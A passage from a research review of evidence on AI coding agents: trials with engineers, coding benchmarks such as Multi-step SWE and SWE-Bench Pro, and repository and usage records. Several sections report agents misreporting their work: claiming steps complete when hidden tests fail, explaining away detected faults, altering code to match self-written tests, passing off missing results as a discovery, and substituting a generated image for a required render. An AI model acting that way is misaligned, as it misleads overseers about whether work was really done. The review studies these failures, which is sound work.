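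The engineers also used the agent badly. They asked it to make every change, even adding a comma, and it kept rewriting large parts of the program until it lost solutions that had been nearly right. For the second day, the researchers gave the agent the language's manual and a file of coding rules. Agent-assisted solutions with no breaches of the company's standards rose from 2 of 10 to 5 of 8, but the programs worked no better. The written rules may have improved the programs' style but not the robot's movements, though the engineers had also had eight weeks to practise.

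Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. On the second day, only the engineer who used AI most finished a task with the agent, while the most experienced robot programmer finished none. With four participants, the result is tentative, but it suggests that a senior engineer can be a beginner with agents.

A much larger trial took place in India in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services company to groups and expected about 5,000 to attend. They planned for some coders to work without AI, some with a weak model and some with stronger ones, while staff who don't normally code would all get AI. Everyone would have seven hours to add features to an internal application whose code had never been public, and hidden tests would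 score the results.

The study varies participants' seniority and how clearly they are told what to build. Participants spend half the day working from precise written requirements and the other half working from the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague explains what they want. The researchers predict that AI will help less with the transcript, and that it will help participants more if they have more years of experience or know more about coding. The prediction about experience is the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found with completion tools. The August 2026 registration includes no results.

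Even this trial leaves out an important part of working out requirements. Each transcript contains everything needed to pass the tests, so nobody has to discover that the newsletter company never checks the database. The researchers also removed any task that their best model solved on its first attempt when given the written requirements. This keeps the test difficult but may understate how much AI helps with the easiest work.

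### Code that someone else has to change

An AI tool that saves time now could lose more time later if it produces code that other people find hard to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some of them using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to other developers, who had to extend them without AI.

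The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original author had used AI. Quality may have been slightly better when the original author used AI habitually, but this was very uncertain. In the first group, AI users finished in 30.7% less time at the median, but developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

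This is reassuring about a single feature in one application, built mostly without agents, but each program went through only one further round of changes. Faults like the one Hashimoto traced to his agent's data structure may not cause much trouble until the third or fourth change. Borg and colleagues suggest further research on code that grows too large and on developers who understand less of what they own.

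### What people learn while using AI

Junior engineers are supposed to learn from the tasks they do. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two small features. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

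Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill engineers need to check AI-written code. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How participants used the assistant seemed to matter. Four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as well as those without AI. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn in the first place. The results therefore don't show that juniors should ask for explanations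 instead of code.

The same paper describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. There too, the gains were largest among people who asked for explanations. So AI doesn't always harm learning. Anthropic's quiz also came too soon after the task to show what the engineers would remember months later.

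A trial with a coding agent found a similar loss of understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game based on noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. All the students then answered questions about their own code and had to add new features with only the chatbot to help.

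The students with the agent built a more accurate first version in less time but understood it much less well. They did only slightly better when adding features, because they started from a better version. After adjusting for the quality of that first version, they did worse. Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better with either tool, but they built better first versions only with the chatbot.

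This makes it harder for an employer to judge a junior's skill from a finished task. It may also be a problem for the junior, since many faults appear only when someone changes the program. However, these were students using GPT-4.1, an older model, and working engineers would normally still have the agent when extending the code. How much weaker understanding hurts them then depends on how often the agent gets stuck.

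### Architecture

No randomised trial has yet tested whether AI leads engineers to better or worse architecture. The tasks in all these trials lasted hours at most. METR asked developers to split longer jobs, and its first trial left out design discussions. Of the tasks in the robot trial, stacking batteries came closest to design because the engineers had to plan an efficient order of movements, but they could see within 45 minutes whether the plan worked.

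It takes years to see whether a decision like splitting the online shop's database was a good one. A direct trial would have to randomly assign many similar companies to either allow or forbid their engineers to use AI for the design, and the companies would have to follow that rule for years. The AI tools would be out of date long before the trial produced results.

A more practical version could extend the second stage of Borg and colleagues' trial. Engineers would design a system with or without AI, and other teams would then make ten or twenty changes to it that the designers didn't know about in advance. The researchers could compare how much effort each change took and whether later changes were harder. This would compress years of maintenance into weeks, though it would miss most of what a company's own staff know about its customers and its past mistakes.

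Researchers may also struggle to find people willing to work without AI. METR has considered having each developer use AI for all their tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part. Giving some teams a weaker model and others a stronger one, as in the Indian trial, would be easier to arrange. It would show whether better models improve architecture, but not whether engineers would have designed the system better without AI.

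## Tests of AI systems on architecture and other open-ended work

Researchers can also test an AI system by itself, using tests called benchmarks. They don't have to find people willing to work without AI, and they can publish results within days of a model's release. Benchmarks are therefore the main evidence on the strongest models of late 2026, which came out after the completed trials with developers. However, they don't measure how well an engineer and an agent work together.

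### How a coding benchmark works

Most coding benchmarks reuse changes that people have already made to public software. SWE-bench Verified, long the best known, contains 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. To make a task, researchers take a bug report and restore the code to its state before the bug was fixed. The model gets the report and the old code, but not the tests that came with the fix. When the model has finished, a program runs those tests and some older ones to check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

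This method needs tasks where a program can tell whether an answer is right, so benchmarks that use it mostly measure work that is easy to check. Such a benchmark could include the online shop's settings page, but not the decision about whether to split its database.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also small. Epoch AI describes them as mainly simple bugs in well-known projects, whose code the models may have seen during training. They resemble the "slam dunks" that Hashimoto left to an agent.

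### Larger changes and unstated requirements

Deng and Da (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to test harder work. The benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including business software, and some of the code isn't public. A professional might need hours or days to solve one problem, and many solutions change several files. The models they tested solved fewer than 45% of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, pass rates on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

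OpenAI also checked whether those tasks were fair. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and these went through two further reviews. The review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total), and the review by experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so weak that an unfinished solution could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

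If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken ones. Weak tests could explain many of these passes, and models may also have happened to meet an unstated requirement or reproduced the original change from their training data. But the improvement is far too large for these problems to explain all of it.

Unstated requirements make a test unfair, so benchmark designers try to remove them. Deng and Da, for example, added enough context to each task to make it solvable. But finding unstated requirements is a large part of an engineer's job. OpenAI points out that the original bug reports were often part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Contributors could ask the maintainers what they wanted, while the model has to work from the description alone. Making a benchmark fairer therefore makes it less like the work that experienced engineers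 say agents do badly.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail the review

METR examined whether code that passes such tests is good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

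Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 34/68 = 50%. Even on this more generous scale, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automated pass rates. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

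Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug properly or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

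The agents had only one attempt, whereas a junior engineer would get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. It found weak signs that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at the best model of each period.

Newer models still have trouble meeting this standard on harder tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. These figures aren't comparable with METR's, because the tasks differ.

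### Choosing between proposals

Some benchmarks include tasks that test a decision instead of coding. SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the hiring site Upwork, and some of its tasks give the model the manager's role. The model reads about a problem and several proposed solutions, then picks one. Its answer counts as correct if the original manager chose the same proposal.

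*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a research survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.9% of these management tasks right but only 26.2% of the coding tasks. The survey concludes that models tend to be better at evaluating proposals than at writing code. The comparison is unfair, however, because guessing almost never produces working code but would pick the right one of four proposals 25% of the time. Both scores date from early 2025, so they don't show what agents can do now.

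The management tasks have a more lasting weakness. Nobody built the rejected proposals, so nobody knows whether one of them would have worked better, and the score measures agreement with one manager. The model also chooses from a list somebody else wrote. For the online shop, the best answer might be to keep one database and agree on a procedure for changing its tables, but a model can't choose that if every proposal splits the database.

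*SWE-Manager* (2026) gives models the problem and the proposals in these tasks, both with and without access to the project's code. Since nothing else differs, the comparison can show how much the code helps a model choose. Researchers could add a third version with notes from the project's staff to find out how much of the remaining difficulty comes from facts that aren't in the code.

### Agents that have to live with their own design

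Architecture matters most when software changes, so another way to test a design is to keep changing the program. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), by Orlanski and colleagues, does this with 36 Python problems. An agent writes a program and then extends it several times, always starting from its own earlier code. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design.

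One example is a program that searches code. At first, it only has to find text that matches a pattern. An agent can do this with regular expressions, a standard notation for such patterns. Later, the program has to find code with a particular structure, such as any call to a certain function, however the programmer laid it out. Regular expressions can't do this reliably, so the agent has to rewrite the whole program. An engineer who had expected the later requirement might have chosen another design at the start.

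*SlopCodeBench* reports that agents' code often deteriorates as they keep editing it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found the same in other benchmarks of this kind, and they built a larger one in November 2026. It has 69 tasks in nine programming languages. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent has two to four hours per step.

In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua, a small programming language, and updates it through five versions of the language:

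1. The agent gets the specification of Lua 5.1 and an otherwise empty project. It has to write a complete interpreter in Java.
2. It gets the specification of Lua 5.2 and has to make its own interpreter follow the new rules.
3. It does the same for Lua 5.3, which treats whole numbers as a separate kind of number. Dividing 10 by 2 used to print 5, but now prints 5.0.
4. It moves the interpreter to Lua 5.4.
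5. It moves the interpreter to Lua 5.5.

After each step, hidden tests run Lua programs and check what they do. The tests include Lua's official tests and altered versions of them, so the agent can't pass just by storing the expected answers. Some of the programs are supposed to stop with an error, which catches interpreters that don't raise errors when they should. The agent passes a step only if it passes every check.

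The third step shows how an early decision can cause trouble. In Lua 5.1 all numbers are of one kind, so an agent can reasonably handle them in whatever way is convenient at each point in the program. An agent that did this in fifty places now has to change all fifty, whereas one that kept the rules for numbers in one place has much less to change. The tests don't measure this design directly, but a bad design makes it easier to miss a necessary change.

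The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 came close behind with 17.8%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 6.9%. No model ever completed 38 of the 69 tasks. (Fable 5.2 came out too late for the comparison.)

These scores don't compare agents with people. One task begins by asking for a PHP interpreter whose reference solution has about 37,000 lines, which few engineers could write in a few hours. Grading is also harsher than in most jobs, where somebody would report the one remaining fault and the engineer would fix it. The testers at Latent Space, who tried GPT-6 Astra on practical work before its release, could likewise see what it was doing and redirect it, which may be partly why they called it one of the first "fully capable AI Engineers".

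It is also unclear how much the agents' own designs caused their failures. If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, it would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. It did far better, so its failures must be concentrated in certain attempts. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Early mistakes that spoil later work would produce this pattern, but so would tasks that are hard from start to finish. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these explanations by starting agents from a correct solution to the earlier steps.

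### Knowing when the work is finished

In *Multi-step SWE*, agents came close to the time limit in only 12% of failed steps. For most of the models, the typical failed step used about a quarter to a third of the time available. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failed tests or missing features but stopped anyway.

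When an agent reported a step as complete and named no shortcoming, the step failed the hidden tests 57% of the time. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 26%, much better than most, but an employer would still need someone to check the work. In the economic theory described earlier, the senior engineer's time for checking limited the gains.

Many agents checked their work only against their own understanding of the task. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 built a program that works out the layout of web pages. The program passed every visible test but got the size of some elements wrong. The visible tests included 2 for the kind of layout it got wrong, and the hidden tests included 22. If an agent misreads a specification and then writes its own tests, the tests contain the same mistake. Successful agents more often compared their program with something independent, such as another program or the original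 application.

Other agents detected the fault but explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation required zero, but accepted this because the older code did the same. It stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reordered two parts of an email command to match a test it had written itself, although the official standard was in its files.

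Every requirement was in the instructions or in the documents they referred to, so unwritten context can't explain these failures. The agents misjudged when to be suspicious, and engineers usually learn that judgement from experience. These failures may be easier to fix than a lack of local knowledge, because designers can add a second agent to check the first one's work.

### Freelance projects and work at Epoch

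The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) shows how quickly agents are improving at less standard work. Its tasks are real freelance projects, each with the client's instructions and files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The projects include web applications and data analysis, but also product design, video and floor plans, so the results aren't specific to software.

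| When | Best agent's model | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the gain in the latest figure one of the most important in the release, although he finds Fable 5.2 hardly better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

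The rise comes from changes in the test setup as well as better models. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until the critic accepted it. The critic helped because agents tended to overrate their own work.

The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent, but it was far too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from the crude 3D model it had built. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which takes some of the same skills as doing the project.

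Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work because employees have to find much of what they need for a job, while freelancers usually get it all in one package. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the AI's work on each task against the requirements it would set for an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, and the missing 35% may include the hardest parts, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

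The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so severely that 22% of its trial runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about those models. The code ran as intended, but a careful researcher would have been suspicious of the result.

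Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability, but none of the six met the standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### Whether the hard tasks are the abstract ones

Abstraction is probably not what limits agents in software design, though experienced engineers sometimes say that agents fail at the abstract parts of their work. Mathematics is more abstract than any software design, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model helped with some of them and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into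 a form that a computer can check.

Mathematical ability does not carry over fully to software either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked it first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, but called it bad at software engineering.

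*Multi-step SWE* allows a comparison between two kinds of software work, optimisation and version upgrades. In the optimisation tasks, the agent must make existing code, such as a cryptography library, run faster without changing its results. This is highly technical work that few engineers can do well. In the version upgrades, such as the Lua task, the agent builds a system and changes it from release to release.

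| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | All nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 34.7% | 45.8% | 15.0% |
| Moving old software to newer tools | 19.2% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Adding features | 12.5% | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| Version upgrades | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

Fable 5.1 did best on the tasks where it could easily measure its progress by timing the code after each change and comparing the results with the original. An agent writing an interpreter has no single number to improve, and its tests may pass even if it gets a rule wrong. But the version upgrades also require far more new code, so feedback may not be the only reason for the difference.

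When engineers call work "abstract", they may mean that nobody has decided what the problem is. A mathematician gives the AI a precise statement to prove, whereas an architect starts with a complaint that four teams keep breaking each other's code and has to decide whether the database is the cause. Agents could be excellent at abstract reasoning and still try to solve the wrong problem.

### Context, goals and feedback

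A better explanation is that agents struggle when they lack context that nobody has written down, when the goal is unclear, or when feedback is late or hard to get. Each of these has some support. METR's maintainers rejected code that worked but ignored the project's conventions. In Epoch's tests, models did worse when the requirements left room for judgement. The agents in *Multi-step SWE* stopped once the visible tests had passed, though they had time to look for other faults.

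AI developers can reply that these limits are disappearing too. Agents can now read a whole codebase and its documents, work for many hours and use other agents as critics. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that this helps with open-ended work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 has helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can create a website and then operate it to check that every feature works. Such an agent could find some of the on-screen faults that engineers used to have to describe to it.

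More time doesn't always help, however. Most of the agents that failed in *Multi-step SWE* had plenty of time left. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting below. A critic can compare the work with the client's instructions, but that comparison can't reveal that the shop's newsletter company never reads the database. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses of such models are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to test for in a benchmark.

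Late feedback seems the most likely of the three obstacles to last. A company can write down what its staff know, and an agent can ask them what they want. An agent could build two versions of the shop's database and compare their speed within a day, but the shop would still have to wait to see whether its teams worked better.

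## Records of use in companies and code repositories

Records of real work cover both engineers and their tools over months or years, while benchmarks leave out the engineer and most experiments last hours or weeks. A project's code repository logs every commit (a saved set of changes) and every pull request. The companies that sell coding assistants also log what users ask for and which code they accept.

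These records don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. However, developers choose when to start using an assistant and which tasks to give it. Output may rise after adoption because a developer has just started a busy project, and the success rate may be high only because developers delegate easy tasks.

### Which changes by agents get accepted

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of changes that five coding agents submitted to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) describes a widely used subset, which runs to 1 August 2025 and contains 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 fairly popular projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that people had merged 71.5% of these into the projects' code, closed 21.6% without merging them, and left the rest open.

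How often coding agents' changes are accepted depends heavily on the kind of change. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), the acceptance rate was 84.0% for routine maintenance, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for changes meant to make code run faster. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also found high rates for documentation and for the scripts that build and test a program, and lower rates for complex or subjective changes.

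This is roughly what experienced engineers would predict. The mix of agents can't explain the gap in merge rates between documentation and features, because OpenAI's Codex, which has the highest merge rate, wrote about two thirds of both. The pattern also appears within a single agent, Devin, which had 71% of its documentation changes merged but only 35% of its performance changes. However, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* points out that reviewers may simply be less strict about documentation.

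The low rate for performance changes is surprising, since agents did best at making code faster in *Multi-step SWE*. But the maintainer of a real project also has to decide whether the extra speed is worth making the code harder to read.

The dataset can't be used to test the claim about interface work, because it sorts changes into types such as "feature", "fix" and "refactor". The online shop's settings page and a new payment system would both count as features. Architecture is even harder to find in these records. The decision to split the shop's database might lead to dozens of pull requests, but it isn't one itself.

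The meaning of a merge also depends on who makes the decision. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), the person operating Codex, Cursor or Claude Code often decides whether to merge the agent's work, and projects accept those agents' performance fixes much as they accept a maintainer's own work. This may be why people merged 82.6% of pull requests by Codex but 43.0% of those by GitHub Copilot. The median decision took less than an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot.

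For a fairer comparison, *Merged, Not Measured* looked at agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers had reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged almost all the approved pull requests in both groups.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a smaller gap, with reviewers accepting 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones. But in AIDev, reviewers accepted only 59.0% of Claude Code's pull requests, so acceptance rates depend on which projects and people the researchers sample. Rejections are also hard to interpret. In research summarised by *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), many rejected pull requests by agents had failed their tests, but others duplicated existing work or had reviewers who stopped responding.

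### What people ask agents to do

Pull requests show only the finished change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions made in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The developers Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 divided the work in much the same way.

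Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Anthropic's figures cover everyone who uses Claude Code interactively, including many people who aren't engineers, so engineers' habits may have changed less.

In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a study of 500 companies by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar, a professor at the University of Chicago. Between July 2025 and March 2026, messages about architecture rose by 52%, compared with 15% for those about interfaces and styling. Highly complex requests rose by 68% and simple ones by 22%. After better models came out, developers took four to six weeks to start giving them more complex work.

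Messages about architecture grew by 52% and those about interface work by 15%, while overall use grew by 44% per user. If Cursor counted all the messages in the same way, architecture's share rose by about 6% (1.52/1.44 = 1.06) and interface work's share fell by a fifth (1.15/1.44 = 0.80). Interface work's share may have fallen because people were already delegating most of it, or because better models need fewer messages to get a screen right. In 2025, one developer asked a less capable model roughly thirty times for an animated banner.

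Message counts also can't show who makes the design decisions. An engineer who messages an agent about architecture might be asking it to explain how two services connect, criticise a plan or choose between plans. The records show that engineers increasingly use agents while working on architecture, but not whether the agents do that work well.

### More code than finished software

Sarkar's earlier (2025) study of Cursor's agent comes closest to an experiment. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he compared 24 organisations that already had access to Cursor with 8 that didn't. After Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code, the first group's weekly merges rose by 39% relative to the second's. The share of changes that teams later reversed didn't rise significantly over the next six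 months.

Cursor chose the date of the change, so the organisations can't have timed it to suit a busy period. But the organisations had chosen to use Cursor, and the comparison group of eight is small. Teams also tend to reverse changes that break something, so counting reversals can miss code that works but is hard to modify.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output from lines of code through to releases (versions packaged for people to use). The researchers combined GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which tool. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

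Completion tools raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

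Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating AI-written code and human work as inputs that can't easily replace each other. A simplified version of their model is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is finished output, X is code, H is human work such as review, and σ measures how easily code can replace that work. σ is estimated at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1 and X doubles while H stays the same, output rises to (½ × 2⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it to only (½)^(−1/3) = 1.26. The equal weights of ½ are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights, as long as human work doesn't increase.

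The data fit this explanation but can't show which human work delays releases. It might be design, review, testing or a manager's approval. Teams might also put more into each release, in which case counting releases would understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. They found more new apps since mid-2025, but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

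Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a large project. To reduce this problem, the study matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. But matching can't account for a developer's plans for the next month.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Who is using AI to code?* and reached a far smaller estimate. They took Python functions from before capable AI tools existed, had one model describe each in English, and had another write a new function from the description. They then trained a program to tell the original functions from the AI-written ones and applied it to code from 80 million commits.

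By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that US developers contributed. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers over time and estimated that this much AI use raised the number of commits by only 2.4%, though they think errors in recognising AI code make this figure too low. The tools of that period were mainly for completion and chat. Demirer and colleagues found an increase of about 40% for completion tools alone. The 26% rise in pull requests in the field experiments with Copilot falls between these two estimates.

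CircleCI, a company that runs automatic checks on new code, has also reported that more code doesn't mean more finished software. Developers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and merge it into the main branch when it is ready. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) compares more than 28 million runs of these checks in September 2025 with the year before:

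| Teams | Runs on feature branches | Runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% |

Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, CircleCI reported that the success rate had risen to 76.7%. The median team's number of main-branch runs was level with the year before, while runs on feature branches had grown by 7.7%.

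CircleCI attributes the pattern to AI, but it didn't measure which teams used AI, and it sells products to speed up checking. Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that a run of the checks is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. If an agent needs ten attempts to pass the tests, it adds ten runs to a feature branch and perhaps one to the main branch. Teams that merge larger batches of work would also have fewer runs on the main branch, even if they finished just as much.

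### Code quality after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied how code changed in 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor instructions file, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. If adopters go from 1,000 added lines a month to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect is 300 lines. This assumes that the adopters would otherwise have grown by the same amount as the similar projects.

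| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings of possible faults | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% |

The warnings come from a program that looks for likely faults without running the code. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow.

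Projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month. This gain had disappeared after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed high. Most of the increase in both came from having more code. These projects had no more warnings than others growing in the same way, but their code was about 9% more complex.

More complex code slows later work, which might explain why the gain disappeared, but He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to at least triple to cancel it out. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects kept some extra speed in months when someone was still editing the instruction file, though people may also edit that file more when they are busy.

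These results may not apply to companies. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company may require reviews that a small public project doesn't. The file also doesn't show how many contributors used Cursor or for how long, and nearly half the projects may have used other AI tools. Agents in late 2026 are much better, but it is unclear whether their code is simpler.

A complexity score doesn't directly measure architecture either. It can identify a function full of nested conditions, but it can't show whether four teams should share a database. The 9% is also compatible with Borg and colleagues' finding that developers could extend AI-assisted code as quickly as other code, because the trial included only one further round of changes.

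### Seven people's transcripts

METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, produced by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, to estimate how much time the tool saved. A model estimated from a condensed version of each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to complete the parts that succeeded. METR estimated the time spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time without AI to estimated time spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

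METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. If someone codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, they are only 2.5 times as productive overall.

One staff member looked back at eight pieces of finished work and found that they wouldn't have done about three and a half of them without AI. These accounted for 47% of the estimated time. If such work were worth nothing, a fourfold time saving would produce only 4 × 0.53 = 2.1 times as much value.

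The model's estimates were probably too high as well. METR compared them with just 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, but mostly higher. One reason is that METR's staff specialise, so they would have done many of the tasks faster than the typical experienced engineer whose time the model was estimating.

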